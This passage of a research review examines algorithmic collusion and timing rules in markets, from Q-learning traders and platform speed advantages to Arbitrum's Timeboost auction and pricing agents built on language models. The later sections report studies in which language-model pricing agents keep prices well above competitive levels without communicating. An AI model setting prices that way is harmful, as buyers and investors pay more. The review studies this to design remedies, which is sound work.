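To test for punishment, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected random order that moved the price against the trained programs. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual trade caused no reaction on average. Orders of 2.5% to 15% made both programs trade more aggressively in the next round, by about the same amount whatever the order's size. The reaction was much weaker a round later. When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively, it gained in that round, but both programs earned less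 than usual in the next.

The programs can learn this without understanding punishment. Early on, when their rivals trade at random, aggressive orders look profitable. Once all the programs trade aggressively, their profit estimates for aggressive orders fall. Eventually cautious orders look better after a moderate price change, and those orders keep price changes moderate. Aggressive orders still look best after a large price change, so the two habits together work as a reward-punishment scheme.

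Dou and colleagues then removed the last price from the programs' inputs. The programs no longer learned to punish, and the index fell to zero. This is stronger evidence than the disturbance test. Every shock in that test pushed the price the way an aggressive trade would, so it can't rule out the problem that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found, where a change in the opposite direction set off the same reaction.

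Removing the price also made the programs' tables 31 times smaller, so the programs visited each remaining entry more often. But even with the price included, random exploration alone led a program to visit each entry about 430 times on average, compared with about 20 in the main pricing simulations of Calvano and colleagues. Too little exploration is therefore a less likely explanation here.

### Giving up on a good trade after bad luck

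In another set of simulations, random orders were about as large as the programs' own. The programs could then learn little from the price about what a rival had done, and they didn't react when the researchers disturbed the price or forced one of them to trade aggressively. Yet each program again earned about 54 units a round. As noise increased from a very low level, collusion first weakened and then strengthened again.

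The explanation is an asymmetry in how the programs learn from luck. In the example, suppose the rival buys 300 shares and noise traders either buy or sell 600:

| | Program buys 300 shares | Program buys 450 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Noise traders buy 600 | $0 | −$6.75 |
| Noise traders sell 600 | $36.00 | $47.25 |
| Average | $18.00 | $20.25 |

Buying 450 shares is better on average than buying 300, but the results vary more. After a run of bad luck, the program's estimate for 450 may fall below its estimate for 300. It then stops buying 450, so it rarely gets new results that would correct the estimate. After a run of good luck, it keeps buying 450 until ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, and this affects large orders most.

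The same bias appeared when there were few inattentive investors, even if noise was low. The market maker then focuses on working out the true value from orders. Informed traders have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, so random orders again dominate the price.

Dou and colleagues call the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity", and describe both as collusion. Only the punishment scheme is tacit collusion in the sense of deterring rivals from trading aggressively. A program with the learning bias could earn more by trading aggressively, and its rivals would not punish it. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that Calvano and colleagues might not count the learning-bias case as collusion.

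Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the programs have no agreement and no intent. The objection is fair given the word's ordinary meaning, but investors lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called. In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024), two learning programs, each trading a large position, had lower costs than in the Nash equilibrium. The researchers found no direct evidence of punishment and also declined to call the result tacit collusion.

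### What a delay or a longer batch would change

The market of Dou and colleagues already works like a batch auction, and both mechanisms still appeared in it. Batching orders therefore isn't enough to prevent either.

To stop collusion, a delay would have to add rounds between an aggressive trade and the punishment. In the example, a program that buys 450 shares while its rival buys 300 gains $2.25 a round until the punishment starts, a permanent return to competition that costs it $2 a round. At the discount factor of 0.95 that Dou and colleagues used, and if the programs could tell with certainty who had traded aggressively, collusion would fail only if the punishment came at least 13 rounds later.

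However, the punishments in the simulations lasted only about two rounds. A program that traded aggressively for two rounds without being detected would earn nearly $4.40 after discounting, and two rounds of competition as punishment would cost it less than $4. One extra round of delay might therefore break the pattern the programs had learned. But they might instead learn to punish for longer, and only a new simulation could show which would happen.

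Exchanges would also struggle to create such a delay. Publishing prices late wouldn't hide them from the traders who took part, because a program that knows its order, its profit and the security's value can calculate the price. The exchange would have to withhold trade results for several rounds, and traders wouldn't know what they owned in the meantime. The simulation without past prices shows what happens when a designer limits a program's memory, which is easier than hiding prices from traders who took part.

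The learning bias doesn't depend on reaction speed, so a delay should leave it largely unchanged. The simulations by Dou and colleagues offer some indirect support. Reducing the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.05, which makes later punishment matter less, weakened collusion in the low-noise market but made little difference in the high-noise market.

A longer batch might reduce the bias by reducing noise. If news and random orders both arrive steadily, a batch 100 times as long collects about 100 times as much informed trading. Random purchases and sales partly cancel out, so their net total grows only about tenfold. Prices would then reveal more, and each result would depend less on luck. But clearer prices also make punishment easier to learn. A longer batch could therefore reduce collusion in a very noisy market and increase it in a less noisy one.

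Less frequent feedback could help too, provided it combined results instead of just delivering them late. If a program revised its estimate only after averaging 100 results for the same order size, the effect of luck would be a tenth as large. Feedback about other order sizes could help more. When noise traders buy 600 shares, a program that bought 450 could calculate that buying 300 would also have earned nothing. It would then lower its estimates for both orders, much as the bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz's study did when they learned the lowest winning bid. Dou and colleagues did not test this remedy, but they warn that restricting programs' memory or complexity could worsen the learning bias.

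A slower market would also slow learning, since the programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. But as with pricing programs, firms can avoid the wait by training them in simulated markets first. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often do this.

### Market makers and the smallest price step

Market makers earn money from the gap between their buying and selling prices, so they collude by keeping that gap wide. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, Cartea, Chang and Penalva studied how programs competing to sell through an order book respond to the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change. The programs observe only their own profits, which are noisy, and not their rivals' prices or a common market price.

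Suppose two market makers both offer a share at 2 cents above its value and each gets half the buyers, so each earns an average of 1 cent per buyer. If the tick is 1 cent, a market maker who undercuts can charge at most 1 cent above value. That wins every buyer but still earns 1 cent per buyer, so neither gains by undercutting. If the tick is half a cent, one of them can charge 1.5 cents above value, win every buyer and earn 1.5 cents from each, so the 2-cent markup is no longer stable.

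Cartea and colleagues prove that the range of stable prices shrinks towards the competitive price as the tick gets smaller. With a small tick, their programs took longer to settle and were more likely to settle above the competitive price, but the extra profit was limited. Q-learning programs did worse than the other kinds and often ended up charging more than any stable price. When that happened, one market maker earned less than the other but did not take better options.

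The model also allows for random latency, in which the best offer doesn't always trade first because it may reach the exchange too late. In the example with a 1-cent tick, suppose the best offer arrives too late a quarter of the time. A market maker that cuts its price from 3 cents above value to 2 now wins only three quarters of the buyers. It earns an average of 1.5 cents across all buyers, the same as before the cut, so 3 cents becomes stable as well.

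A random speed bump could therefore weaken competition if it often kept a better offer from reaching the book in time. The effect would be small if market makers rarely changed their prices, since a better offer already in the book has priority. A batch auction would avoid the problem for offers that arrived in the same batch, because the cheapest would trade first. Cartea and colleagues didn't test either rule.

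Cont and Xiong have studied learning and tacit collusion in dealer markets, where customers trade directly with dealers. Dealers often can't see the prices their rivals quote privately. A delay in publishing completed trades could therefore hide more in these markets than on an exchange that displays its offers, though a dealer would still notice lost customers.

### Overpricing without rivals to punish

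Prices can also rise because the increase benefits both sides of a trade. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models a market maker, which decides how strongly orders move the price, and a trader, which decides how much to buy or sell. Both own shares and try to increase the current market value of their cash and shares.

Suppose the market maker owns 600 shares, the trader owns 400 and the price is $10. The trader buys 10 shares at $10.10, which becomes the new price. The market maker's wealth rises by $60 and the trader's by $40, although nothing about the company has changed. In the model, the trade price equals the expected next price, so neither expects to profit from the trade itself. They gain only because the shares they already own are worth more on paper.

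The market maker therefore learns to let purchases push the price up while keeping sales from pushing it down. If half the orders are purchases that each raise the price by 1%, and half are sales that each lower it by 0.5%, the price will typically be about 28% too high after 100 trades. Foscari and colleagues prove that a broad class of simple learning rules reaches this kind of overpricing in finite time. One such rule is gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step in whatever direction seems to increase wealth.

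The incentive disappears if the two sides' holdings add up to zero, as in prediction markets, where every bet that an event will happen has a matching bet that it won't. It remains if the two sides care about long-run wealth instead of immediate gains. Foscari and colleagues don't expect real prices to rise forever, and they deliberately left out forces that would push prices back down. Their two players each represent one whole side of the market, so the model can't show whether competition between individual traders would stop the overpricing.

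Delaying both sides' orders would not remove this incentive, because neither side is deterring the other. At most, it would slow the price rise if fewer trades took place. Batching might do more, because a purchase and a sale of the same size would cancel out in one batch but could leave the price higher than before if executed in sequence. Foscari and colleagues did not model batches and left alternative market designs to future work.

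### Evidence from real markets

None of these studies observed learning programs colluding in a live market, and Dou and colleagues describe theirs as a proof of concept. The best-known case of suspected tacit collusion among market makers involved people. In 1994, Christie and Schultz showed that Nasdaq market makers avoided prices ending in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the smallest gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents instead of 12.5. Cartea and colleagues say the finding helped cause the switch to decimal prices in 2000.

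Dou and colleagues cite Chen, Peng and Zhou (2024), who found that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from small investors who trade on price patterns. In the simulations, similar investors lost the most when noise was low. Foscari and colleagues cite Zhang and Zhang (2025) as real-world evidence that algorithms can turn small pricing errors into bubbles. Neither finding establishes collusion, since competing programs could also exploit small investors or follow a rising price. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) likewise argues that high profits do not establish collusion, since they appeared in its simulations both with and without other signs of tacit collusion.

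A direct comparison of market rules would help, but *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) compares continuous trading with batch auctions only conceptually. It distinguishes properties that follow from a market's rules, such as which order trades first, from those that depend on how traders adapt. Collusion is of the second kind, which makes it much harder to rule out by proof. Three traders who each take four actions can produce about 34,000 sequences of events, and four traders who each take five can produce nearly 12 billion. Batches would reduce these numbers because the order of events within a batch doesn't matter, but researchers would still have to account for what the traders learn between batches.

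*The Market Is the Reward* (2026) points out that evaluations of financial AI usually change the agent and keep the market fixed. It cites a recent central-bank review that calls the design of rules for markets of AI agents important and largely unstudied.

Regulators have mostly issued warnings. In *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an undated Wharton interview, Dou says that the SEC has warned about market manipulation by AI and that a 2024 report by US Senate committee staff echoed the concern. Dou adds that regulators had not yet explained how existing rules apply to AI trading. Antitrust enforcement usually looks for communication or shared intent, and these programs have neither. The SEC has also approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning.

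## Who would impose a timing rule, and how would participants get round it?

The companies that run markets could impose timing rules most easily, but many of them profit from the speed differences these rules would remove. Traders also find ways round the rules. The blockchain network Arbitrum delayed most transactions and auctioned the right to skip the delay. Three firms won nearly every auction, and the two largest traders later stopped bidding seriously against each other.

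### What a platform earns from unequal speed

Brown and MacKay extended their coercion model to a platform that takes a share of its sellers' profits. The platform decides how quickly one of its two sellers can respond to the other and how firmly that seller is committed to its pricing program. It maximises

$$\pi+\psi\,CS$$

where $\pi$ is the sellers' combined profit, $CS$ is what buyers gain from their purchases beyond the price they pay, and $\psi$ is how much the platform cares about buyers. If the slow seller changes its price once an hour, the platform does best with these settings:

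| Weight on buyers | Fast seller responds after | Fast seller's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | No speed advantage | None |
| 0.5 | 46 minutes | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | Just under 30 minutes | Full |
| 0 | About 12 minutes | Full |

Even a platform that ignores buyers' interests wouldn't let a seller respond instantly to a rival's price, because such extreme coercion pushes the slow seller's price so high that the sellers' combined profits fall.

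A platform that sells its own goods has a stronger reason to keep a speed advantage for itself. At a weight of 0.5, it would respond instantly to the other seller. Brown and MacKay point to the case against Amazon in which the US Federal Trade Commission alleges that the company detects price changes across the internet within hours and reacts automatically.

The platform chooses equal speed if it values a dollar for buyers at least as much as a dollar for sellers. Nobody has measured how much weight a real platform gives to buyers' dollars relative to sellers'. The weight is probably above zero because buyers can leave an expensive marketplace, but a dominant platform has less reason to worry about losing them.

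### Can a slow market keep its traders?

Stock exchanges have a similar conflict of interest. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) argues that competition keeps trading fees low, so exchanges make their extra profit by selling speed. An exchange that switched to batch auctions would make its own fast connections less valuable. This helps explain why small challengers such as IEX, which had little of this income to lose, are among the exchanges that have tried speed bumps.

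An exchange might also fear that its traders would move to a faster one. The evidence is mixed. Chakrabarty, Huang and Jain (2020) found in *Effects of a Speed Bump on Market Quality and Exchange Competition* that exchanges with no plans for a speed bump lost market share after another exchange introduced one, and that their share prices suffered. But Aquis lifted its ban on fast firms accepting offers partly because customers wanted to trade quickly, and IEX has remained small.

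A government can impose a timing rule on a whole market, as Germany did with fuel, although many German stations broke the rule. A single platform's rule applies only on its own website. Suppose a marketplace hides every new price for a day. A seller that wants to keep prices high can still check its rivals' own websites. If a rival posts a price cut there, the seller can immediately submit a matching cut to the marketplace, which defeats the delay.

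### Sending many copies

If each order faces its own random delay, a trader can send several copies and rely on the one with the shortest delay. If two traders react at the same moment and one sends nine copies while the other sends one, the trader with nine copies wins 90% of the time, whatever the range of possible delays.

Copies are cheap on stock exchanges, where traders can usually cancel orders for free. On a blockchain, even a failed copy usually costs a fee. If two traders compete for a prize worth $V$ and each copy costs $c$, each does best by sending

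$$n=\frac{V}{4c}$$

copies. For a $1 prize and a fee of one cent, that is 25 copies each, and together the traders spend 50 cents. If the fee falls to a tenth of a cent, they send 250 copies each and still spend 50 cents. Lower fees multiply the traffic without reducing the amount wasted.

Traders send duplicate transactions to get round random delays on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for low fees and then records them on the larger Ethereum blockchain. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) explains that the relays carrying transactions to such networks add these delays, so a faster connection helps less than it would on a stock exchange. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) found that speculative transactions were common on three of these low-fee networks but almost absent on Ethereum itself. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026) cites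 similar evidence from Solana, another fast blockchain with low fees. These networks differ from Ethereum in other ways too, but a platform that adopts a random delay would be wise to charge for each order or limit each trader to one.

### Buying a way out of the delay

Arbitrum introduced an auction called Timeboost in April 2025, partly to reduce this spam. Ordinary transactions waited 200 milliseconds, while the winner of each auction could send transactions without this delay for one minute. Bids were sealed, and the winner paid the second-highest bid or a minimum price. Most traders who used this express lane were exploiting price differences between Arbitrum and large exchanges such as Binance. When a price moved on Binance, the winner had a head start in trading at the old price on Arbitrum. Latency arbitrage therefore continued under Timeboost, which sold an advantage in it to the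 highest bidder.

Offchain Labs, which developed Timeboost, expected competitive bidding to prevent lasting control of the express lane. It argued in *Debunking Common Misconceptions About Timeboost* that a dominant player would have to keep outbidding everyone else. Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025) studied nearly 500,000 auctions up to April 2026 in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*. Two trading firms, Wintermute and Selini Capital, won 77% of them. Together with Kairos, a service that resold access to the express lane, the two firms won 99.7%.

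At first the two trading firms bid against each other. On 12 February 2026 they stopped bidding or cut their bids sharply, and began to use the express lane through Kairos. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kairos won 99.6% of the auctions over the following six days, usually at close to the minimum price. Arbitrum then raised the minimum price to 7.5 times its previous level, and only 194 of the roughly 10,000 auctions in the next week received a bid.

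After Arbitrum restored the old minimum, all three firms bid in most auctions and so appeared to compete, but Kairos's median bid was 0.0182 ether (Ethereum's currency), while the medians for Wintermute and Selini were 0.0027 and 0.0021. The winner typically paid about 15% of its own bid, compared with 63% before the change. A second-price auction suits this arrangement because the expected winner can bid high enough to discourage outsiders and still pay only what its main rivals bid.

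With resale, the same two firms remained dominant, their estimated profits stayed broadly similar, and Arbitrum received less. This fits weaker competition better than it fits an innocent explanation, in which resale gave each moment of priority to whoever valued it most. That should have raised total trading profits and brought in a wider range of traders, but Öz and colleagues found little sign of either. They suggest that Kairos may have acted as a hub through which the two firms coordinated, perhaps without intending to. They saw no explicit agreement. Because the firms' payments to Kairos were private, it is unclear who kept the money that Arbitrum lost.

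Timeboost was meant to remedy a race, but it created a new market in which a few bidders could keep the price down at the expense of Arbitrum's treasury. A platform that sells exemptions from a delay therefore also has to guard against collusion among the buyers. Öz and colleagues suggest making winners pay their own bids, or raising the minimum price when markets are volatile and priority is worth more. They estimate that a volatility-based minimum would have recovered at least 80% of the sum of the top bids between August 2025 and January 2026, assuming that bidders would not have changed their behaviour. That assumption seems optimistic after the bidding strike in February.

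### Did the spam stop?

Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with similar networks and found that duplicate transactions fell after Timeboost began, while the platform's revenue rose. Messias and Ferreira Torres are more critical, reporting that the share of all Arbitrum transactions that failed fell only from 13.8% to 12.6%, and that 30% of express-lane transactions failed.

The two results are compatible. A trader who sends one transaction and loses the race adds to the failures but not to the duplicates. The express lane also carried mostly arbitrage, which often fails wherever it takes place, so a failure rate of 30% doesn't show that the lane made things worse. The comparison with other networks is a better test of what Timeboost changed, because it accounts for trends that affected every network.

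Kairos brought back some of the problem. When it controlled the express lane, about 41% of the transactions there failed. Messias and Ferreira Torres examined one block in which Kairos submitted six transactions. Two succeeded and paid Kairos, while the other four failed and paid it nothing. When they replayed each transaction alone, all six succeeded, so the first two had apparently used up the opportunity. Traders have little reason to send fewer transactions if they don't pay for priority on the ones that fail.

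Many traders never bought the exemption. In the online discussion of Offchain Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), the proposal to abolish Timeboost, the advisory firm Entropy reported that 87% of arbitrage within Arbitrum and about 98% of liquidations (forced sales of borrowers' collateral) did not use the express lane. These traders all faced the same delay, so they could still race one another.

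### Waiting until the last moment

Timeboost's auction closed 15 seconds before the minute it covered, so bidders had to guess how much prices would move. They were poor at predicting which minutes would be profitable, though much better at predicting which hours would be. Öz and colleagues measured how well the ranking of winning bids matched the ranking of the profits that followed, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For single minutes, the figure was 0.45 for Wintermute and 0.34 for Selini. For averages over an hour, it was 0.80.

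Kairos collected transactions in batches of about 100 milliseconds, so traders could decide much later, after an opportunity had appeared. An early deadline therefore created demand for a service that got round it.

Arbitrum abolished Timeboost on 23 September 2026, according to its *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61*. Traders now attach a fee to each transaction, and the network processes the transactions with the highest fees first in each 125-millisecond round. *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)*, also from Arbitrum, explains that having to forecast a whole minute ahead had kept many traders out, and that some newer applications need frequent access, which an auction with a single winner could not provide.

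Offchain Labs also claimed in its proposal that bidding on every transaction makes collusion "structurally harder". This is plausible because a small trader that spots an unusual opportunity can now outbid the large firms for it. But the same few firms also bid against each other far more often, and frequent contact usually makes it easier to punish a rival. It is too early to tell whether the new system makes collusion harder.

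Low fees alone wouldn't prove collusion either. Base, another network built on Ethereum, replaced one two-second auction with ten auctions of 200 milliseconds in July 2025. In *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026) compared about 3,000 automated arbitrage traders with similar accounts and estimated that the change cut the traders' fees by 59%. Their explanation, which doesn't involve collusion, is that fewer rivals arrive in time to bid for the same opportunity when auctions are shorter. Speed still matters, because a trader who misses one auction can lose to a lower bid in it. They estimate that this happened in at most 2.7% of contested opportunities, measured by value.

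This gives the operator a financial interest in how long each round lasts. For the next two years, Offchain Labs can set the length of Arbitrum's rounds anywhere from 25 to 250 milliseconds, and the proposal allows it to do so for reasons that include raising revenue. If Arbitrum's traders behave like those on Base, longer rounds would bring in more money.

### Moments that everyone can predict

A timing rule can also help firms coordinate by giving them a shared moment to act. BP's Thursday price rises in Perth worked partly because every station changed its price at the same time, so rivals that followed the pattern could raise their prices together.

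Automated trades also cluster at predictable times. Timeboost's rounds began nine seconds before each clock minute, and Öz and colleagues found a sharp jump in trading around the tenth second of the round, just as the new minute began. Programs may have been set to act on the minute, but regular updates on other exchanges could also have caused the jump. The pattern shows that programs can trade at about the same time without an instruction from the platform, but it doesn't show that they were coordinating their prices.

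Random timing would make it harder for participants to coordinate price rises. Suppose each fuel station could change its price once a day, at a random time drawn separately for each station each day. A station that raised its price would wait an average of 14 hours before a given rival could follow. Under a common deadline, stations that expect each other to raise prices can do so at the same time.

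With random timing, drivers would no longer know when fuel was cheapest, and Germany originally introduced its rule because prices were confusing. Random timing also doesn't stop pricing programs from colluding if they can observe each other's current prices, as Conjeaud and colleagues found.

### Rewarding price cuts instead

A platform could instead make undercutting more profitable by showing sellers to more buyers when they cut their prices. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, find that such rules can in theory undermine collusion even if sellers are infinitely patient, which no delay of fixed length can do.

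A platform can make undercutting profitable for even very patient sellers by giving a lasting reward to the seller that cuts its price. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per round while they collude and 4 per round in a price war. If one undercuts, it earns 15 for one round before the war begins. Without a lasting reward, a very patient seller would refuse to undercut, because the later losses would eventually outweigh the gain. But if the platform keeps favouring the seller that cut its price, so that it earns 11 per round even during the war, that seller earns more in every round than it would by colluding.

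In simulations with learning programs, Johnson and colleagues found that a platform may need more complicated rules that take past behaviour into account and treat sellers unequally. These rules stopped the programs from taking turns winning customers and sharing the profits.

Unlike a timing rule, steering requires control over what buyers see. A marketplace has that control, but a fuel regulator can't hide an expensive station from someone driving past it. Austria's price-comparison site comes close by leaving out the prices of expensive stations. Sellers would also have to accept unequal treatment, and they might reasonably suspect that a platform selling its own goods favours itself.

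### Auditing the prices

A regulator could also leave the market's timing alone and check whether each seller's prices make sense for a competing firm. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test of the data that a pricing program collects. The test is based on regret, the extra profit the seller could have earned by charging different prices.

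In the standard two-firm market, when both sellers charge the monopoly price, one can raise its profit from 0.337 to 0.41 a round by undercutting the other. A seller that doesn't undercut therefore has a regret of about 0.07. A seller that competes well should have almost none. The test would also detect programs that keep prices high because they never try a profitable cut, a problem that delaying retaliation doesn't address.

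A lenient audit would check only whether one fixed price would have earned the seller more over the whole period. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that a rival can manipulate programs that meet only this standard into charging high prices. Their own audit uses calibrated regret, which measures, for each price the seller charged, how much more a different price would have earned on the same occasions. If the data are consistent with several levels of regret, the auditor assumes the highest. Sellers no longer have to try every possible price, as the earlier version required, but they still need enough evidence to show that their prices were reasonable.

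An audit needs much more information than a timing rule does. The regulator must see each seller's prices and sales, know or infer its costs, and have enough data to distinguish regret from chance. Suppose profit varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 a round, and a program tries the lower price in 1% of rounds. It would need about 73 trials, or 7,300 rounds, before a regret of 0.07 was twice the standard error. A program that sets a price every minute would produce that data in five days. If a timing rule limited it to one price a day, the audit would take 20 years.

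## Would timing rules work on agents built on language models?

Pricing agents built on language models can read a timing rule and reason about it before they set any prices, so a delay could work on them much faster than on Q-learning programs. It could also fail, because these agents seem to start out wary of price wars, whether or not rivals would retaliate. None of the pricing experiments below varied timing on its own. The case for a timing rule is stronger for agents that shop on customers' behalf, because they tend to accept whichever offer arrives first.

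### Collusion within a few hundred rounds

A language model learns from a vast amount of text, which probably includes textbook accounts of pricing and price wars. To use one as a pricing agent, a seller sends it a prompt containing written instructions and recent sales figures, and asks for the next price. The model doesn't change between rounds, so it adapts only through what each new prompt contains, such as past prices and the notes it wrote to itself.

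Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) first showed that agents built on language models can collude, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They put two GPT-4 agents in the standard two-firm market for 300 rounds. The agents set prices simultaneously, saw both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds and couldn't communicate. Their prompts asked for long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. One version warned against actions that undermine profitability, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The other said that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, but prices still averaged 1.69, nearly halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

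Newer models give mixed results. When Fish and colleagues retested the first prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 and the collusion index, calculated from their profit figures, was 0.43. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found weaker effects with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt but only 29% with the second.

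Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied how much the agents cared about the future and what they could see. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompts, and impatient ones had zero. The table shows average prices relative to the competitive price:

| | DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | +22% | +57% |
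| One patient, one impatient | +10% | +36% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% | −29% |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see its rival's prices | +7% | +42% |

The GPT-5-mini agents charged about 2.31, so far above the monopoly price of 1.925 that it reduced their profits. By the market's profit formula, two firms charging that price have a collusion index of only 0.14, compared with 0.91 for the DeepSeek pair. Both GPT-5-mini agents would have earned more if one had cut its price to the monopoly level and the other had matched it immediately. Fear of retaliation is therefore a poor reason to charge so much, and delaying retaliation may not bring the price down.

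Adding sellers made collusion harder, though perhaps less than the published figures suggest. With five DeepSeek agents, the lowest price at the end averaged 1.51, which Keppo and colleagues report as 3% above the competitive price. But they used the competitive price for two sellers. The same formula gives about 1.31 for five sellers, so even the lowest price was about 15% above the competitive level.

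All these agents settle far sooner than Q-learning programs. The two patient DeepSeek agents took an average of 195 rounds, including the 100 consecutive rounds in which their prices had to stay within 5% of each other. At one price a day, that is about six and a half months, compared with more than two thousand years for the programs of Calvano and colleagues. Slowing the market would therefore give regulators little extra time.

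### Would a delay make a price cut look safer?

A delay deters collusion only if an agent gives less weight to punishment that comes later. The evidence on whether these agents do this is contradictory. The DeepSeek agents charged less when their prompts specified a lower discount factor. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price hardly changed (1.685 with the instruction, 1.689 without it), and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. Fish and colleagues speculate that even an instruction to care less about the future made the agents think about it more. Announcing a long delay might have the same effect.

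The retaliation that a delay would postpone may also be weak. In the GPT-4 runs with the higher prices, when one firm cut its price by 10 cents, its rival cut by about 1 cent in the next round, and roughly half of each change carried over to the round after. If both firms charge 1.80 and one makes a small cut for a single round, the profit formula implies that it gains more than three times what a response in that proportion would later cost it. The measured response is an average over ordinary play, and a large or repeated cut might provoke a harsher one. Still, it suggests that the agents overestimated the retaliation they would usually face.

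Writing about price wars in an agent's plans affects its prices. Fish and colleagues reset completed runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war and erased its other notes. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences recommending undercutting lowered them by 0.038. If agents avoid price wars because of their training text, they might ignore a delay unless someone points it out. Telling them explicitly that rivals can't respond for 20 rounds might change their pricing at once.

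Staggering the agents' updates probably wouldn't help much. It lowered prices among the stateless learners of Conjeaud and colleagues by disrupting spontaneous coupling, which depends on outdated estimates. A language model doesn't keep a table of such estimates and can compare its past prices and profits, so it may not reach high prices this way.

### Slower revisions and hidden prices

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a timing rule. Some of its agents chose a price every round after reading the full record of both firms' prices. Others saw only a summary of their own results and revised their strategy every 25 or 50 rounds. Their strategy assigned a probability to each possible price, and a computer used those probabilities to draw a price each round.

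In a market for identical goods, the agents that chose every round kept prices high, and consumers received 15% of the total gains from trade. With the slower agents, prices fell close to the competitive level and consumers received 95%. This is consistent with the theory of reaction lags, under which a lag of 50 rounds would be long enough to break collusion between firms that discount by 5% a round.

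But the two kinds of agent also saw different information, and that seems to have mattered more. In the market with slightly different products, Bichler and colleagues tested some features separately, running each version five times. The agents that chose every round charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full record with a summary, cut the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive price by roughly half. Letting the agents choose probabilities instead of a price made no difference. Making all the changes together, including letting agents revise only every 50 rounds, cut the gap by 87%. The longer interval may have contributed, but none of these comparisons changed it alone.

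Even if it did contribute, revising a strategy every 50 rounds differs from holding a price constant for 50 rounds, because the slower agents' prices could still change every round. Sellers might also choose to revise slowly without any rule, because calling a language model for every price is expensive.

Hiding prices doesn't always restore competition. In one run, an agent that could see both firms' prices competed with one that saw only its own results. The first agent kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. The market price averaged 0.26, though a competitive price would have been at most about 0.13. When both agents could see prices, the average was 0.36, the highest price allowed. A platform that publishes prices late could therefore weaken collusion without ending it.

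Telling auction bidders the lowest bid that would have won may also fail with language models, though it stopped Q-learning programs from keeping their bids low. Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 bidders this information, along with a prompt stressing that lower bids mean lower payments. Each bidder earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, nearly a quarter of what it would have earned if both had bid almost nothing. When the prompt instead stressed that higher bids win more often, each earned only 0.6%.

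### Shopping agents that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. The buying agents search for businesses, message them and receive offers. Every model tested favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some tests.

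When a customer's agent accepts the first offer it receives, the result is closer to a race for speed than to collusion. Suppose one restaurant replies after one second and charges $12, while another replies after five seconds and charges $10. The second restaurant would gain more from faster software than from a lower price. The platform could hold all offers for ten seconds and show them together. That would be a timing rule, because it fixes when the agent sees its options, and it would work much like a batch auction.

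Bansal and colleagues didn't test this remedy, but another of their results suggests it could work. When a search returned three identical businesses in one list, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 chose each about equally often. These models seem to compare options reasonably well when the options appear together. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, chose the last business on the list more than half the time.

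*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, though its agents were searching for answers instead of shopping. It compared agents that opened documents one at a time with agents that received all the evidence at once. The order of the first results affected nine models by 8 to 66 percentage points when they searched step by step. When the models received everything together, the study detected an effect in only one of ten. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests weren't equally difficult, but Claude Opus 5's results suggest that stopping too soon was part of the problem. When a document supporting a wrong answer came first, the model gave that answer in 43% of the trials in which it never opened the document supporting the right one, and in none of the 58 in which it did.

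Other studies disagree about how much bias remains when agents choose from a list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most models choosing among 48 randomly ordered songs, and less than in people. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), position changed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only a point or two. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that shopping agents strongly preferred early options, and *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents chose products from the top half of the display 77% of the time. *PriceBench* (2026) requires a model to pass a test for position bias before measuring its other preferences.

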